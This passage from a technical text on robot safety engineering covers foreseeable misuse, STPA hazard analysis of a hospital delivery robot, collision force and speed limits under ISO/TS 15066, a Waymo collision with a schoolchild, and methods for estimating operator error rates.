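中国新闻周刊 quotes the manager of another amusement park, under a changed name, as saying that anyone who can afford a robot can go into the business of putting on such shows, and that learning to use the remote is very easy. His own park has four regular operators, and a second person watches for safety at every show. But he knew of no common standard by which an operator could judge what was good enough, and said that precautions such as a cordon or a minimum age depended on each park's conscience.

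### Where foreseeable misuse ends

Many people who commented online on the Urumqi video blamed the boy for standing too close, or his parents for letting him. Blame matters in a claim for compensation, but the designer only needs to predict what children will do, and they will of course stand close to a robot that performs for them.

ISO 12100 takes this approach. It counts misuse as foreseeable if the behaviour is predictable, even when the person is at fault. Besides the lapses and shortcuts mentioned earlier, the standard's examples include losing control of the machine, acting by reflex when something goes wrong, and the behaviour of children and disabled people.

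The wheelchair user in the last example fits badly under "misuse" because she isn't using the robot at all. If the designer files her there, her presence looks like an exception for which a warning might be enough. She belongs in the list of operating conditions, along with the width of the corridor, and the robot has to be able to deal with her on every trip.

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. This includes harm from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. The standard also covers help from a remote operator and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting a lane-keeping system to watch the road. It does not legally apply to a robot in a corridor, but a learned controller can also hurt someone without any part failing.

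ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls feature abuse. This exclusion can be hard to apply. For example, some drivers have hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car would register hands on it. They did so deliberately and against the instructions, but manufacturers could foresee it once videos of the trick were circulating, so ISO 12100's test of predictability would include it.

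For the hospital robot, predictability is the better test, because the person who gets hurt may not be the one who misbehaves. If a teenager covers the camera with a coat, the robot may run into a patient. Frequency matters too. The fleet in the earlier example makes 480 trips a day, or about 175,000 a year. If somebody jumps in front of a robot on one trip in 10,000, that happens about 18 times a year, which is too often for the designer to treat as a freak event.

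The list needs a limit, because a robot that allowed for everything people could do would never move. A designer can reasonably leave out someone who opens the casing with tools and cuts the scanner's cable in order to hurt people. The list should include staff who tape over the scanner because it keeps stopping the robot, since their motive is obvious and designers following ISO 12100 should consider why people would want to defeat a safeguard. For cases between these two, porters, cleaners and ward sisters are a better guide than the designer's own sense of what is reasonable. If they have seen people do something to beds, trolleys or lifts, people will probably do it to the robot.

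Once a behaviour is on the list, someone has to estimate how often it will happen and how badly it could end. Some entries will need no action, but if the designer leaves a behaviour out because it seemed silly, nobody will make those estimates.

### Which standard covers a corridor

The most detailed robot standards are for factories. ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), which covers industrial robot installations, excludes service robots to which the public can have access. It also does not cover hazards "when the public or non-working adults have access", or those from the mobility of a robot mounted on a moving platform. It covers only specified conditions of misuse that the integrator, the company that installs the robot, could reasonably foresee. Compliance with ISO 10218-2 is therefore very little evidence that a robot is safe around visitors in a hospital corridor.

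ISO 13482 comes closer. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and the revision extends it to service robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. ISO registered the final draft for approval on 24 July 2025 but had not published it by June 2026. The draft excludes industrial and medical robots. A robot that only carries medicines would presumably count as a service robot, but one that also lifted a patient might not. The version ISO (2024) sent out for comment had no requirements for robots in road traffic or for carrying people.

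ISO is also working on requirements common to industrial and service robots. Its working draft of April 2026, ISO/WD 25874.2, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts their access, whereas people of "any age or ability" may use service robots. This distinction is right for a hospital, but the draft is at an early stage and may change a lot.

The new edition of ISO 12100, the general standard, may also not be ready when the EU machinery regulation starts to apply. Voting on its third draft closed on 15 September 2026, according to Certifico, an Italian site on technical regulation. The 2010 edition remains in force but does not cover all of the regulation's essential requirements.

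*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were similarly slow to adapt to the technology. A designer who waits for a standard to list the people who can be hurt will get that list too late.

### Tracing a command to an injury

The last step is to connect each entry in the list of people and their habits to a command that could hurt someone. The list doesn't protect anyone by itself, as Uber's staff training in Tempe showed.

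System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, does this by treating the machine and the people around it as a set of controllers that give commands and receive information. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, and then the hazards, in Leveson's sense of the word, that could lead to them. For the hospital robot there might be two losses:

- L1: a person suffers an injury.
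- L2: a patient's treatment suffers because a delivery fails or because the robot is in the way.

The hospital could add others. ISO 12100 does not cover harm to domestic animals or property, as DIN notes, but nothing in STPA stops the hospital from including an assistance dog. Three hazards lead to the losses:

- H1: the robot moves towards a person with too little distance left to stop.
- H2: the robot or its arm presses against a person or traps part of the body.
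- H3: the robot stands where it blocks a bed, an exit or someone who cannot get round it.

H3 is on the list because a robot can also do harm by standing still. If it stops across a doorway during a cardiac arrest, it can harm the patient indirectly by delaying the people trying to help.

The next step is to draw the control structure. A small version fits in a table:

| Who or what gives commands | Commands | Information received |
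|---|---|---|
| Ward nurse | Destination; open the drawer | Touchscreen; direct view of the robot |
| Remote operator | Stop; resume; approve a detour | Alerts and camera pictures from eight robots |
| Learned controller | Speed, steering, arm movements | Cameras, laser scanner, wheel sensors, the operator's commands |
| Protective-stop circuit | Cut the drive | Second scanner, bumper |

A full diagram would also include the manufacturer, which sends out updates, and the hospital's management, which decides on training. Lesage's *Considering human/machine interactions* applies STPA to a factory robot that works beside people, and it treats training as a command too. Training can be missed when, for example, nobody notices that a new worker needs it. The same could happen with an agency nurse on her first night.

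A command can be unsafe in four ways, and Lesage's robot shows all of them as it takes a component from a worker's hand. It may fail to take the component, which stalls the production line. It may take it while moving too fast near the worker, or grab it before the worker has let go. Or it may release the component too early, before anything has secured it. The same four questions, put to the hospital robot, produce many unsafe control actions, including these:

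| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The learned controller does not stop the arm when someone reaches into the drawer | H2 |
| Given | The remote operator sends "resume" while a person is beside the wheels | H2 |
| Too early or too late | The learned controller starts to brake when a person is already closer than the stopping distance | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The protective-stop circuit lets the wheels turn again because a person has fallen below the scanner's view | H1, H2 |

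The analyst then develops causal scenarios, which explain how each of these could happen. Two of them show how much detail the method can reveal.

**The child in the doorway.** A boy visiting his grandmother discovers that the robot stops when he stands in front of it. He does this several times, from three metres away. His younger sister copies him, but she jumps out of a doorway when the robot is 60 cm away.

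The robot travels 30 cm in the quarter of a second it takes to react. If it then brakes at 2 m/s², it needs another 36 cm to stop, or 66 cm in all. With the learned controller alone, it would hit the girl at about 0.5 m/s.

The second scanner, which triggers at half a metre, may react faster. If it cuts the drive within a tenth of a second, the robot stops in 48 cm, with 2 cm to spare. But that stop takes 0.7 seconds, and a child walking towards the robot at 1 m/s covers 70 cm in that time. To avoid contact, the scanner would have to trigger at about 1.2 m, and the robot would then keep stopping for people walking past. Slowing the robot to 0.6 m/s reduces the required trigger distance to 55 cm, so the cheapest remedy is to go slowly past doorways.

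No part fails in this scenario, and the girl does only what she has seen work. The scenario also shows that the original design was wrong to use half a metre, which had seemed a sensible distance.

Robot 3 stops because its side camera detects a wheelchair. The operator gets an alert saying "obstacle" and opens the front camera, which shows an empty corridor. Most of the stops that morning were for laundry bags, and robot 7 is holding up a lift, so the operator presses "resume". On this robot, that makes the controller ignore the obstacle it stopped for. The second scanner scans at shin height, above the wheelchair's footrests, and detects nothing. The robot turns and traps the wheelchair user's foot.

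Stefanakos and colleagues explain that, for human operators, an analyst using STPA looks for missing or unclear feedback, a mistaken understanding of what the machine is doing, and gaps in instructions. This operator's screen showed a view from the wrong side, and the operator had good reason to think that stops were usually false alarms. If the inquiry had settled on carelessness as the cause, it would have ended before anyone looked at the screen.

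Several requirements follow from the two scenarios:

1. Within two metres of a doorway or corner, the robot travels at no more than 0.6 m/s, and a device outside the network enforces the limit.
2. The second scanner triggers at a distance that covers the robot's stopping distance and a walking person's approach in the meantime.
3. The sensors that can stop the wheels cover every side of the robot, down to the height of a footrest.
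4. After a stop, the operator's screen shows the picture from the side on which the robot detected something.
5. "Resume" never makes the robot disregard an obstacle within its reach, and the robot covers the first metre at no more than 0.3 m/s.

An engineer can test each of these. None of them asks parents to hold on to their children or operators to concentrate harder.

### What other methods find and miss

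In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each component can fail and trace the consequences. For the hospital robot, they would soon find a cracked scanner window, a sticking brake and a broken bumper cable, all of which belong on the list. They would probably miss the scenarios involving the child and the wheelchair user, because every component worked in both. A team can extend the method to include "operator presses resume at the wrong moment" as a failure, but FMEA doesn't particularly lead the team to ask what was on the screen.

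Guideword analysis is a way to find how a system could depart from its intended behavior. In the best-known version, HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Study), which dates from the 1960s, a team applies words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each step or flow in the design. Applying "early" to the "resume" command leads the team to consider an operator who restarts the robot before the person has moved away. Applying "late" to braking identifies the right hazard, but the team still has to think of specific cases, such as a child playing a game.

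The MammoBot project used a guideword method and STPA together. Its robot supports patients under the arms during X-rays, when radiation keeps staff from doing so. Many of these patients use wheelchairs, and each will use the robot only about once every three years. Stefanakos and colleagues worked with radiographers and future users to draw a diagram of the procedure in eight stages. They then applied five guidewords from a HAZOP variant for computer systems to each action and decision: omission, commission, early, late and value.

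This revealed problems such as arm movements that began before the system had checked the patient's posture. The team then applied STPA to the actions of the people involved and found that a radiographer might accept a posture before the patient had settled, and that a patient might move before the arms had returned to rest or fail to report discomfort.

The results led the team to revise the specification, which had originally required the robot to respond to a radiographer's command in under a second. The robot must now first confirm that start-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready, and the one-second limit applies only after that. The team also added a waiting period after each change of posture and a fresh check after every interruption. These conditions are similar to those on the hospital robot's "resume" command. In both cases the designers built in the protection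 instead of relying on training.

Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many of the hazards came from bad timing and misunderstandings, without any component failing. That is plausible, but their methods made this result more likely, because two of the five guidewords are about timing and the team applied STPA only to human actions. MammoBot is still a prototype that the team had tried on a mannequin and a colleague, so nobody knows yet which of the predicted errors real patients will make.

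They also write that analysts often think STPA finds everything the older methods do and more. Their study cannot test this, because they used one method for the technical faults and the other for the human errors. A fair comparison would have separate teams apply the methods to the same machine and count what each team missed. Given the evidence from MammoBot, it is safer to treat the methods as complementary. A sticking brake can appear in STPA as the reason a stop command had no effect, but only if the analyst asks why the command might fail. With FMEA, the analyst reaches the brake by going down the parts list.

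STPA also doesn't estimate how often anything will happen, and it produces a great deal of material. Lesage warns that working through every combination leads to an explosion in the number of actions and causes, while dividing the system into smaller pieces may hide the interactions between them. With a learned controller, the analyst may also be unable to trace causes very far. The analyst can check the screen to see why an operator believed the corridor was clear, but may only be able to guess how training data led a network to output "go".

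None of these methods can prove that a list is complete. Lesage notes that STPA, for example, has no criterion for whether its lists of unsafe actions and their causes are complete. A team can show that it applied every guideword to every box in a diagram, but it has no similar way to show that the diagram includes every box it should. If the designer left out the patient who holds on to the robot for support, applying the guidewords won't add her to the analysis. ISO 21448 allows for this by treating unknown hazardous situations as a separate category, which the manufacturer must try to shrink through testing and observation.

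A method ecologists use to count fish can give a designer a rough estimate of how many hazardous scenarios are missing. Two teams analyse the robot separately. Suppose one finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so if the teams worked independently, it probably found about half of all the scenarios. That puts the total at about 60. Together the teams found 50, so about ten are missing.

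The true number is probably higher than the estimate, because the teams are never fully independent and both can easily find the obvious scenarios. If nobody on either team has worked a night shift, both teams will leave out the barefoot patient, and the estimate will not include her.

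## Estimating the injury to a bystander

The hospital robot would hit the girl in the doorway at about 0.5 m/s if only its learned controller slowed it down. Before deciding how much to spend on preventing that, the designer needs to know whether the impact would probably frighten her, bruise her or break her nose. Robotics engineers usually express severity as the force or pressure on the body, while road-vehicle engineers use the speed of impact.

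### Force, pressure and a wall

The usual starting point for robots is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, which gives force and pressure limits for each part of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that ISO carried these limits over unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2 in 2025. ISO states that the specification does not apply to non-industrial robots, although its principles can be useful elsewhere, and that it expects the values to change. A designer who uses the limits for a hospital robot therefore has to justify applying them there.

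A robot has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. Force matters most for broad or padded surfaces and pressure for edges and corners, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. For a short blow to the chest, *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses a pressure limit of 240 N per square centimetre. If the corner of the robot's drawer touches a quarter of a square centimetre of skin, it reaches that limit at 60 N. A flat panel is allowed to push more than four times as hard.

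The limits also depend on whether the person can move away. ISO distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot strikes someone who is free to recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps part of the body against something else, such as a wall or a bed. The body can tolerate more force briefly than it can for long, so the specification allows at least twice as much force in contacts shorter than half a second. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies a limit of 280 N in its collision tests for the first half second after impact and 140 N afterwards.

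### From a force to a speed

A designer can set a robot's speed in advance, but not the force of a collision. Zanella and colleagues relate the two by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot's effective mass, m_R. The other, m_H, is the mass of the part of the person involved in the collision, and the spring, with stiffness k, represents the flesh.

The spring shortens until both masses are moving at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. The masses have then lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where v is the robot's speed on arrival and μ is a combined mass, smaller than either of the two. The spring holds this energy, which equals F²/2k when the force is F. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within the limit:

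v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for an adult chest: 140 N of sustained force, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. With the force doubled for a passing blow and the hospital robot's 60 kg, the calculation is:

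μ = (40 × 60) / (40 + 60) = 24 kg

v = 280 / √(24 × 25,000) ≈ 0.36 m/s

That is less than a third of the robot's top speed. At 1.2 m/s the same model gives a peak force of about 930 N.

The force peaks about a twentieth of a second after contact, when the chest has compressed by 11 mm. A robot that stops when it detects a collision can do little to reduce this peak. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that robots which detect contact from changes in motor current react too slowly to reduce it much. The bumper is still useful because it can stop the motors from continuing to push after the first blow, and the formula doesn't account for that continued pushing.

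Changing the robot's mass has only a small effect on the permitted speed. Doubling its effective mass to 120 kg lowers the limit from 0.36 to 0.32 m/s, because the limit depends more on the person's smaller mass. Padding helps more. Padding as soft as the chest halves the combined stiffness and raises the original 0.36 m/s limit to 0.51 m/s. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* tested two robot arms with protective skins and found that the formula's predictions were more accurate overall when it accounted for the skin's softness.

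Suppose instead that the visitor has her back to a wall. She can't recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend using the lower force limit and treating her mass as infinite, which makes μ equal to the robot's full 60 kg. The permitted speed falls to 0.11 m/s. The specification itself changes only the force limit, which would give 0.18 m/s.

The same calculation for the parts of the body that a low, wheeled robot is more likely to hit gives these speeds:

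| Part of the body | Sustained force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Passing blow | Against a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.36 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
| Pelvis | 180 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.46 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.34 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.18 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

If the robot's base sticks out in front, it will reach the shin first, so a designer who checked only the chest would set the speed limit twice as high as it should be. The table also casts doubt on a rule in the final draft of ISO 10218-2, reported in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, that any contact below 0.25 m/s is safe. At that speed, this robot would exert about 310 N on the chest of a person against a wall, more than twice the sustained limit.

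### A child in the formula

A designer who wants to protect children might replace the adult's 40 kg with a small child's 15 kg and leave everything else alone:

μ = (15 × 60) / (15 + 60) = 12 kg

v = 280 / √(12 × 25,000) ≈ 0.51 m/s

When a child's lower mass is entered, the formula allows the robot to hit a child 40 per cent faster than an adult. The arithmetic is correct, because a lighter body is pushed away more easily and less energy goes into compressing it. But the calculation still assumes that a small child's chest can withstand 280 N and is as stiff as an adult's.

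Scaling the mass more carefully makes the result worse. The adult's effective mass of 40 kg is the part of a 75 kg body that resists a blow to the chest. By the same proportion, a 15 kg child would have an effective mass of 8 kg, and the permitted speed would rise to 0.67 m/s.

The estimate still lacks a figure for the force a child can tolerate. If that force is below about 200 N, and the stiffness is the same, the robot has to go slower for a 15 kg child than for an adult, despite the child's lower mass. For the girl in the doorway, assuming a mass of 15 kg, the model gives a force of about 270 N at 0.5 m/s. This is just inside the adult limit, so a designer who had changed only the mass would have approved the collision.

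### Whose pain set the limits

The specification's limits are meant to mark where pain begins. Zanella and colleagues trace them partly to a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) reports that the existing limits came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them in experiments on people. The two accounts are compatible if the pressure limits came from the Mainz study and the force limits, including the 140 N limit for the chest, came from the literature.

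The Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, later measured both kinds of limit. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) describes tests in which a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg struck volunteers wearing sleep masks and headphones. The researchers raised the speed in small steps until the volunteer felt slight pain and said "stop".

For a blunt blow to the breastbone, the volunteers' thresholds ranged from 15 to 240 N, all below the 280 N in the specification. Behrens and Pliske proposed limits of 110 N for the breastbone and 120 N for the chest muscle. The formula would give the hospital robot a speed of about 0.15 m/s at those forces. This figure is rough because Behrens and Zimmermann warn against combining the new limits with the old stiffness values.

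Most people hit at one of the new limits would still feel at least slight pain. Following the specification's method, the researchers set each limit at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the thresholds were at or below it.

A force limit based on pain is still defensible because injury takes more force, so the limit leaves a margin. The doctors who supervised the Fraunhofer tests found that the forces causing pain were well below those that cause severe injury. Data on mild injuries are also scarce, according to Zanella and colleagues, because most injury measurements come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents.

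That margin holds for the people in the tests. The Fraunhofer researchers excluded anyone above working age, and the doctors turned away volunteers whose medical conditions might put them at risk. Many people in a hospital corridor would not have qualified. A patient with brittle bones may break a rib at a force that a healthy 40-year-old finds unpleasant, and a patient with nerve damage may feel no pain at all. It is unclear what the limit means for someone with a fresh surgical wound in the chest.

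The formula also covers the collision only up to the moment of greatest force, so it leaves out injuries from a fall. In the model, a robot arriving at the permitted 0.36 m/s has by that moment set the visitor's upper body moving at 0.22 m/s. Most adults would take a step back, but someone with a walking frame may fall and be injured by hitting the floor.

### Heads and faces

The specification lists 130 N for the skull and forehead and 65 N for the face, but according to *Safe physical HRI*, the specification allows no contact with the head while the robot has any energy. If a designer used the face values in the formula anyway, the hospital robot could travel at only 0.12 m/s.

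The Fraunhofer team tested light blows to the head and arrived at limits of 130 N for the forehead, 80 N for the temple and 70 N for the jaw muscle. It did not test the neck muscle, because the doctors feared that pressure on nearby nerves could make a volunteer faint and fall. Behrens and Pliske estimated the limit for the neck muscle from the one for the jaw.

In a factory, a designer can often keep the robot below head height, but in a hospital corridor no height is below everyone's head. The girl's head is level with the drawer, a wheelchair user's is not much higher, and a visitor tying a shoe may have his face near the bumper.

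So at delivery speed the robot has to avoid contact altogether, because it can't go slowly enough to rely on gentle collisions. Even at the 0.15 m/s suggested by the Fraunhofer limits, it would take more than five minutes to travel a 50 m corridor and would still be moving too fast for contact with a face. The force limits are useful for choosing padding, rounding corners and judging the collisions that still happen.

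### Cars: how fast and what shape

A car weighs so much more than a pedestrian that μ in the contact formula is nearly equal to the pedestrian's mass, so the car's exact mass hardly affects the impact. Speed matters far more, and researchers have enough crash records to estimate the chance of death directly from speed.

Rosén and Sander (2009), in *Pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed*, fitted a curve to German crashes in which the front of a car hit an adult. With v in km/h, the probability of death is:

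P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

The curve gives a risk of about 1.5 per cent at 30 km/h, 8 per cent at 50 and 35 per cent at 70, so small differences in braking can change the risk a great deal. Uber's car in Tempe hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, where the risk is 23 per cent. If the car had braked immediately, the impact speeds estimated earlier imply a risk of 8 per cent under Uber's old jerk limit (50 km/h) and 2 per cent under its new one (35 km/h).

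The risk curve differs between samples. Tefft's *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013) estimates from American crashes that the risk of death reaches 10 per cent at 24 mph (39 km/h), about three times the German figure. It also finds that a 70-year-old's risk is similar to that of a 30-year-old hit almost 12 mph (19 km/h) faster. That difference is larger than many of the speed reductions that designers work hard to achieve.

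More recent research has examined vehicle shape. A low, sloping front usually hits an adult's legs and tips them onto the bonnet, whereas a tall, blunt one hits the torso and pushes them forwards. *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity in motor vehicle crashes* (Hu, Monfort and Cicchino, 2024) examines almost 18,000 crashes and reports that vehicles with bonnets higher than 40 inches (102 cm) were about 45 per cent more likely to kill the pedestrian than those with sloping fronts and bonnets of 30 inches (76 cm) or less. Even a bonnet of ordinary height may be level with a child's chest. Similarly, the height of the hospital robot's front edge determines whether it hits a person's hip or face.

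### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl outside her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is the fullest official account so far.

The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out on the kerb side of the last one, went round the front of it and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its right headlight, when she had almost crossed its path from the left.

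The student fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. Police said she had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

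Waymo presented the collision as evidence for its system. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company said the car had slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. It said its peer-reviewed model showed that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph. But both speeds come from Waymo, and the NTSB's account gives no impact speed.

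If the car and the human driver brake equally hard, at 8 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to a quarter of a second in reaction time. A computer monitoring the gap between two vehicles could plausibly react that much sooner.

The comparison assumes, however, that the human driver is also doing 17 mph. HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* reports that regulators questioned whether 17 mph was a responsible speed, whatever the posted limit. According to NHTSA, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, so a careful driver might have expected a child to run out.

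We can test this objection with Waymo's own figures. Suppose the attentive driver needs three quarters of a second to react. Starting from 15 mph instead of 17, the driver would have hit the girl at about 9 mph. Starting from 12 mph, both the driver and the Waymo car would have stopped before reaching her. By this rough estimate, slowing by 5 mph beforehand would have helped her more than the computer's faster reactions did.

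In Waymo's favour, the speed limit at that spot was 25 mph (40 km/h), and the car was already well below it. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier, which the car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. To settle the argument, investigators would have to find out how fast careful drivers pass that school at drop-off time, because average drivers may also go too fast there.

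Two federal agencies are investigating. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 3,067 vehicles on 28 January. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the agency is examining how the system is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, whether the system keeps to speed limits, and what it does after a collision. The NTSB, which can make recommendations but not enforce them, published its preliminary account on 3 March and had not determined a probable cause by early September. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a separate recall query in November into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations.

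### How often, and to whom

The estimate combines how severely a collision would injure each kind of person with how often people of that kind are in the way. These two factors are linked, because the people a collision hurts most are often the least able to avoid it.

At the rates assumed earlier for the hospital fleet, a robot turns towards a person about 3.5 times a year, and half of those people get clear. Now let nine in ten of them be mobile adults and one in ten a frail patient who never gets clear in time, and let a collision seriously injure 1 per cent of the adults and 30 per cent of the patients. (All these numbers are invented.)

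| | Mobile adults | Frail patients | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the way, per year | 3.15 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Collisions per year | 1.4 | 0.35 | 1.75 |
| Chance of serious injury in a collision | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Serious injuries per year | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.12 |

The hospital can expect one serious injury in about eight years. The average chance of serious injury, 7 per cent per collision, is seven times too high for the adults and less than a quarter of the true figure for the frail patients. Frail patients make up a tenth of the people in the way and suffer almost nine tenths of the serious injuries.

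An engineer who tracks only the number of collisions could easily reduce it without preventing many serious injuries. Suppose a louder warning sound halves the collisions with mobile adults but does nothing for patients who can't move quickly. Collisions could fall by 40 per cent overall while serious injuries fall by only 6 per cent. Slowing the robot outside the wards where frail patients walk might barely change the number of collisions but prevent far more of the serious injuries.

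Even the column for frail patients shows an average. A patient recovering from a hip operation may walk the same corridor four times a day for two weeks, on a physiotherapist's orders, and meet the robot dozens of times. The designer should estimate the risk to such a patient as well as the risk for the corridor as a whole.

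## Estimating how often the operator will err

The remote operator, like the controller, can mistakenly send a robot into someone. In the wheelchair scenario, the operator trapped a person's foot by pressing "resume" once. The designer needs to know what kinds of error the operator will make, and roughly how often.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Psychologists commonly sort errors into four kinds. In a slip, a person intends the right action and performs another. In a lapse, the person forgets something. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention was wrong. In a violation, the person deliberately breaks a rule, usually without meaning to harm anyone.

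| Kind | At the remote desk | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The operator means to press "stop" for robot 4 and hits "resume", the next button along | Separate the buttons and give them different shapes |
| Lapse | The operator parks robot 2 in front of a ward door to let a bed pass, turns to robot 7 and forgets robot 2 | A reminder that sounds after a minute |
| Mistake | The operator thinks robot 3 has stopped for a laundry bag, but it has stopped for a wheelchair | A picture from the side where the robot detected something |
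| Violation | A rule says to check all four cameras before "resume", and the operator checks one because five robots are waiting | Fewer robots per operator, or all four pictures on one screen |

A remedy for one kind of error may do nothing for another. An "Are you sure?" box may catch a slip, but an operator who is making a mistake is sure. Training can correct a false belief about why robots stop. It does little against slips, which skilled people make because they no longer think about each movement. A reminder of the rule won't prevent the violation, since the operator knows the rule and has five robots waiting. (The Therac-25 operator at Tyler made a slip when she typed "x" for "e", and a mistake when she took the machine's pause for a harmless one.)

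Violations often point to a badly designed task. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) describes workers who drained water from the bottom of fuel tanks. The procedure required them to sample the liquid to find where the water ended and the fuel began. None of them did, because they could smell, hear and see the difference, and the drain's fittings made sampling awkward. An analyst who had read only the procedure would have estimated the error rate of a step that nobody performed. For the same reason, the hospital robot's designer should spend a few shifts at the remote desk before estimating error rates.

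### Breaking the task into steps

Human reliability analysis is a set of methods for estimating human error probability, the share of attempts at a task that a person gets wrong. In the 1960s engineers treated people like any other component and tried to compile databases of their failure rates. The effort faded, mainly because people make choices and their surroundings strongly affect their performance. The Energy Institute gives the example of a simple task that a person might get wrong once in 10,000 attempts in an ideal laboratory and once in ten under severe stress or distraction. Later methods therefore start from a base rate and adjust it for the conditions.

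The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) came out of the American nuclear industry, and its handbook dates from 1983. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) lists its steps. The analyst breaks the task into elements, gives each one an error probability from the handbook's tables, and adjusts these for conditions such as stress. The analyst then allows for dependence, since one error can make another more likely. Finally, the analyst uses an event tree, a diagram that branches into success and failure at each element, to calculate the probability of error for the whole task.

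Before pressing "resume", the operator has to select the right robot, open the right camera and recognise anyone in the picture. Suppose the error probabilities are 0.003, 0.01 and 0.01, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is:

1 − (0.997 × 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.023

Adding the three numbers gives almost the same answer, and the handbook permits this shortcut when none of them exceeds 0.01. THERP also emphasizes recovery more than most methods do. If the robot moves slowly through its first metre and the operator notices half of the errors in time, the figure falls to about 0.011.

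The breakdown is useful even if the numbers are rough. Selecting the wrong robot accounts for only about an eighth of the total here, so a better list of robots would prevent fewer errors than a better choice of camera. The drawback is that assessors may need one or two weeks of training, and a full analysis takes a team.

### HEART and the "resume" button

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker because it can treat the task as a whole. Jerry Williams proposed it in 1985. The analyst chooses one of nine general types of task, each with a base error rate, and then picks the conditions that apply from a list of 38. Each condition has a factor, F, which is the most it can multiply the error rate. The analyst also judges how far the condition applies, as a weight w between 0 and 1:

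error probability = base rate × [(F₁ − 1) × w₁ + 1] × [(F₂ − 1) × w₂ + 1] × …

A weight of 0 turns the bracket into 1, so the condition has no effect. A weight of 1 applies the full factor.

For example, when a robot has stopped because someone is beside it, the operator has to notice that person before deciding whether to press "resume". The analyst treats this as a quick, routine task with a base error rate of 0.02. Time shortage has a factor of 11, and the analyst gives it a weight of 0.2 because the operator is somewhat short of time. Poor signal has a factor of 10, and the analyst gives it a weight of 0.1 because the camera picture is slightly unclear.

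Time shortage: (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3

Poor signal: (10 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 1.9

0.02 × 3 × 1.9 ≈ 0.11

The operator would miss the person about one time in nine. This is a rate per occasion, and the Energy Institute warns that some risk studies use such rates without adjusting for how often people do the task. Suppose the fleet's 480 daily trips lead to 24 stops that need the operator, and somebody is within reach at one stop in 50. The operator would then restart a robot beside a person about once every 18 days.

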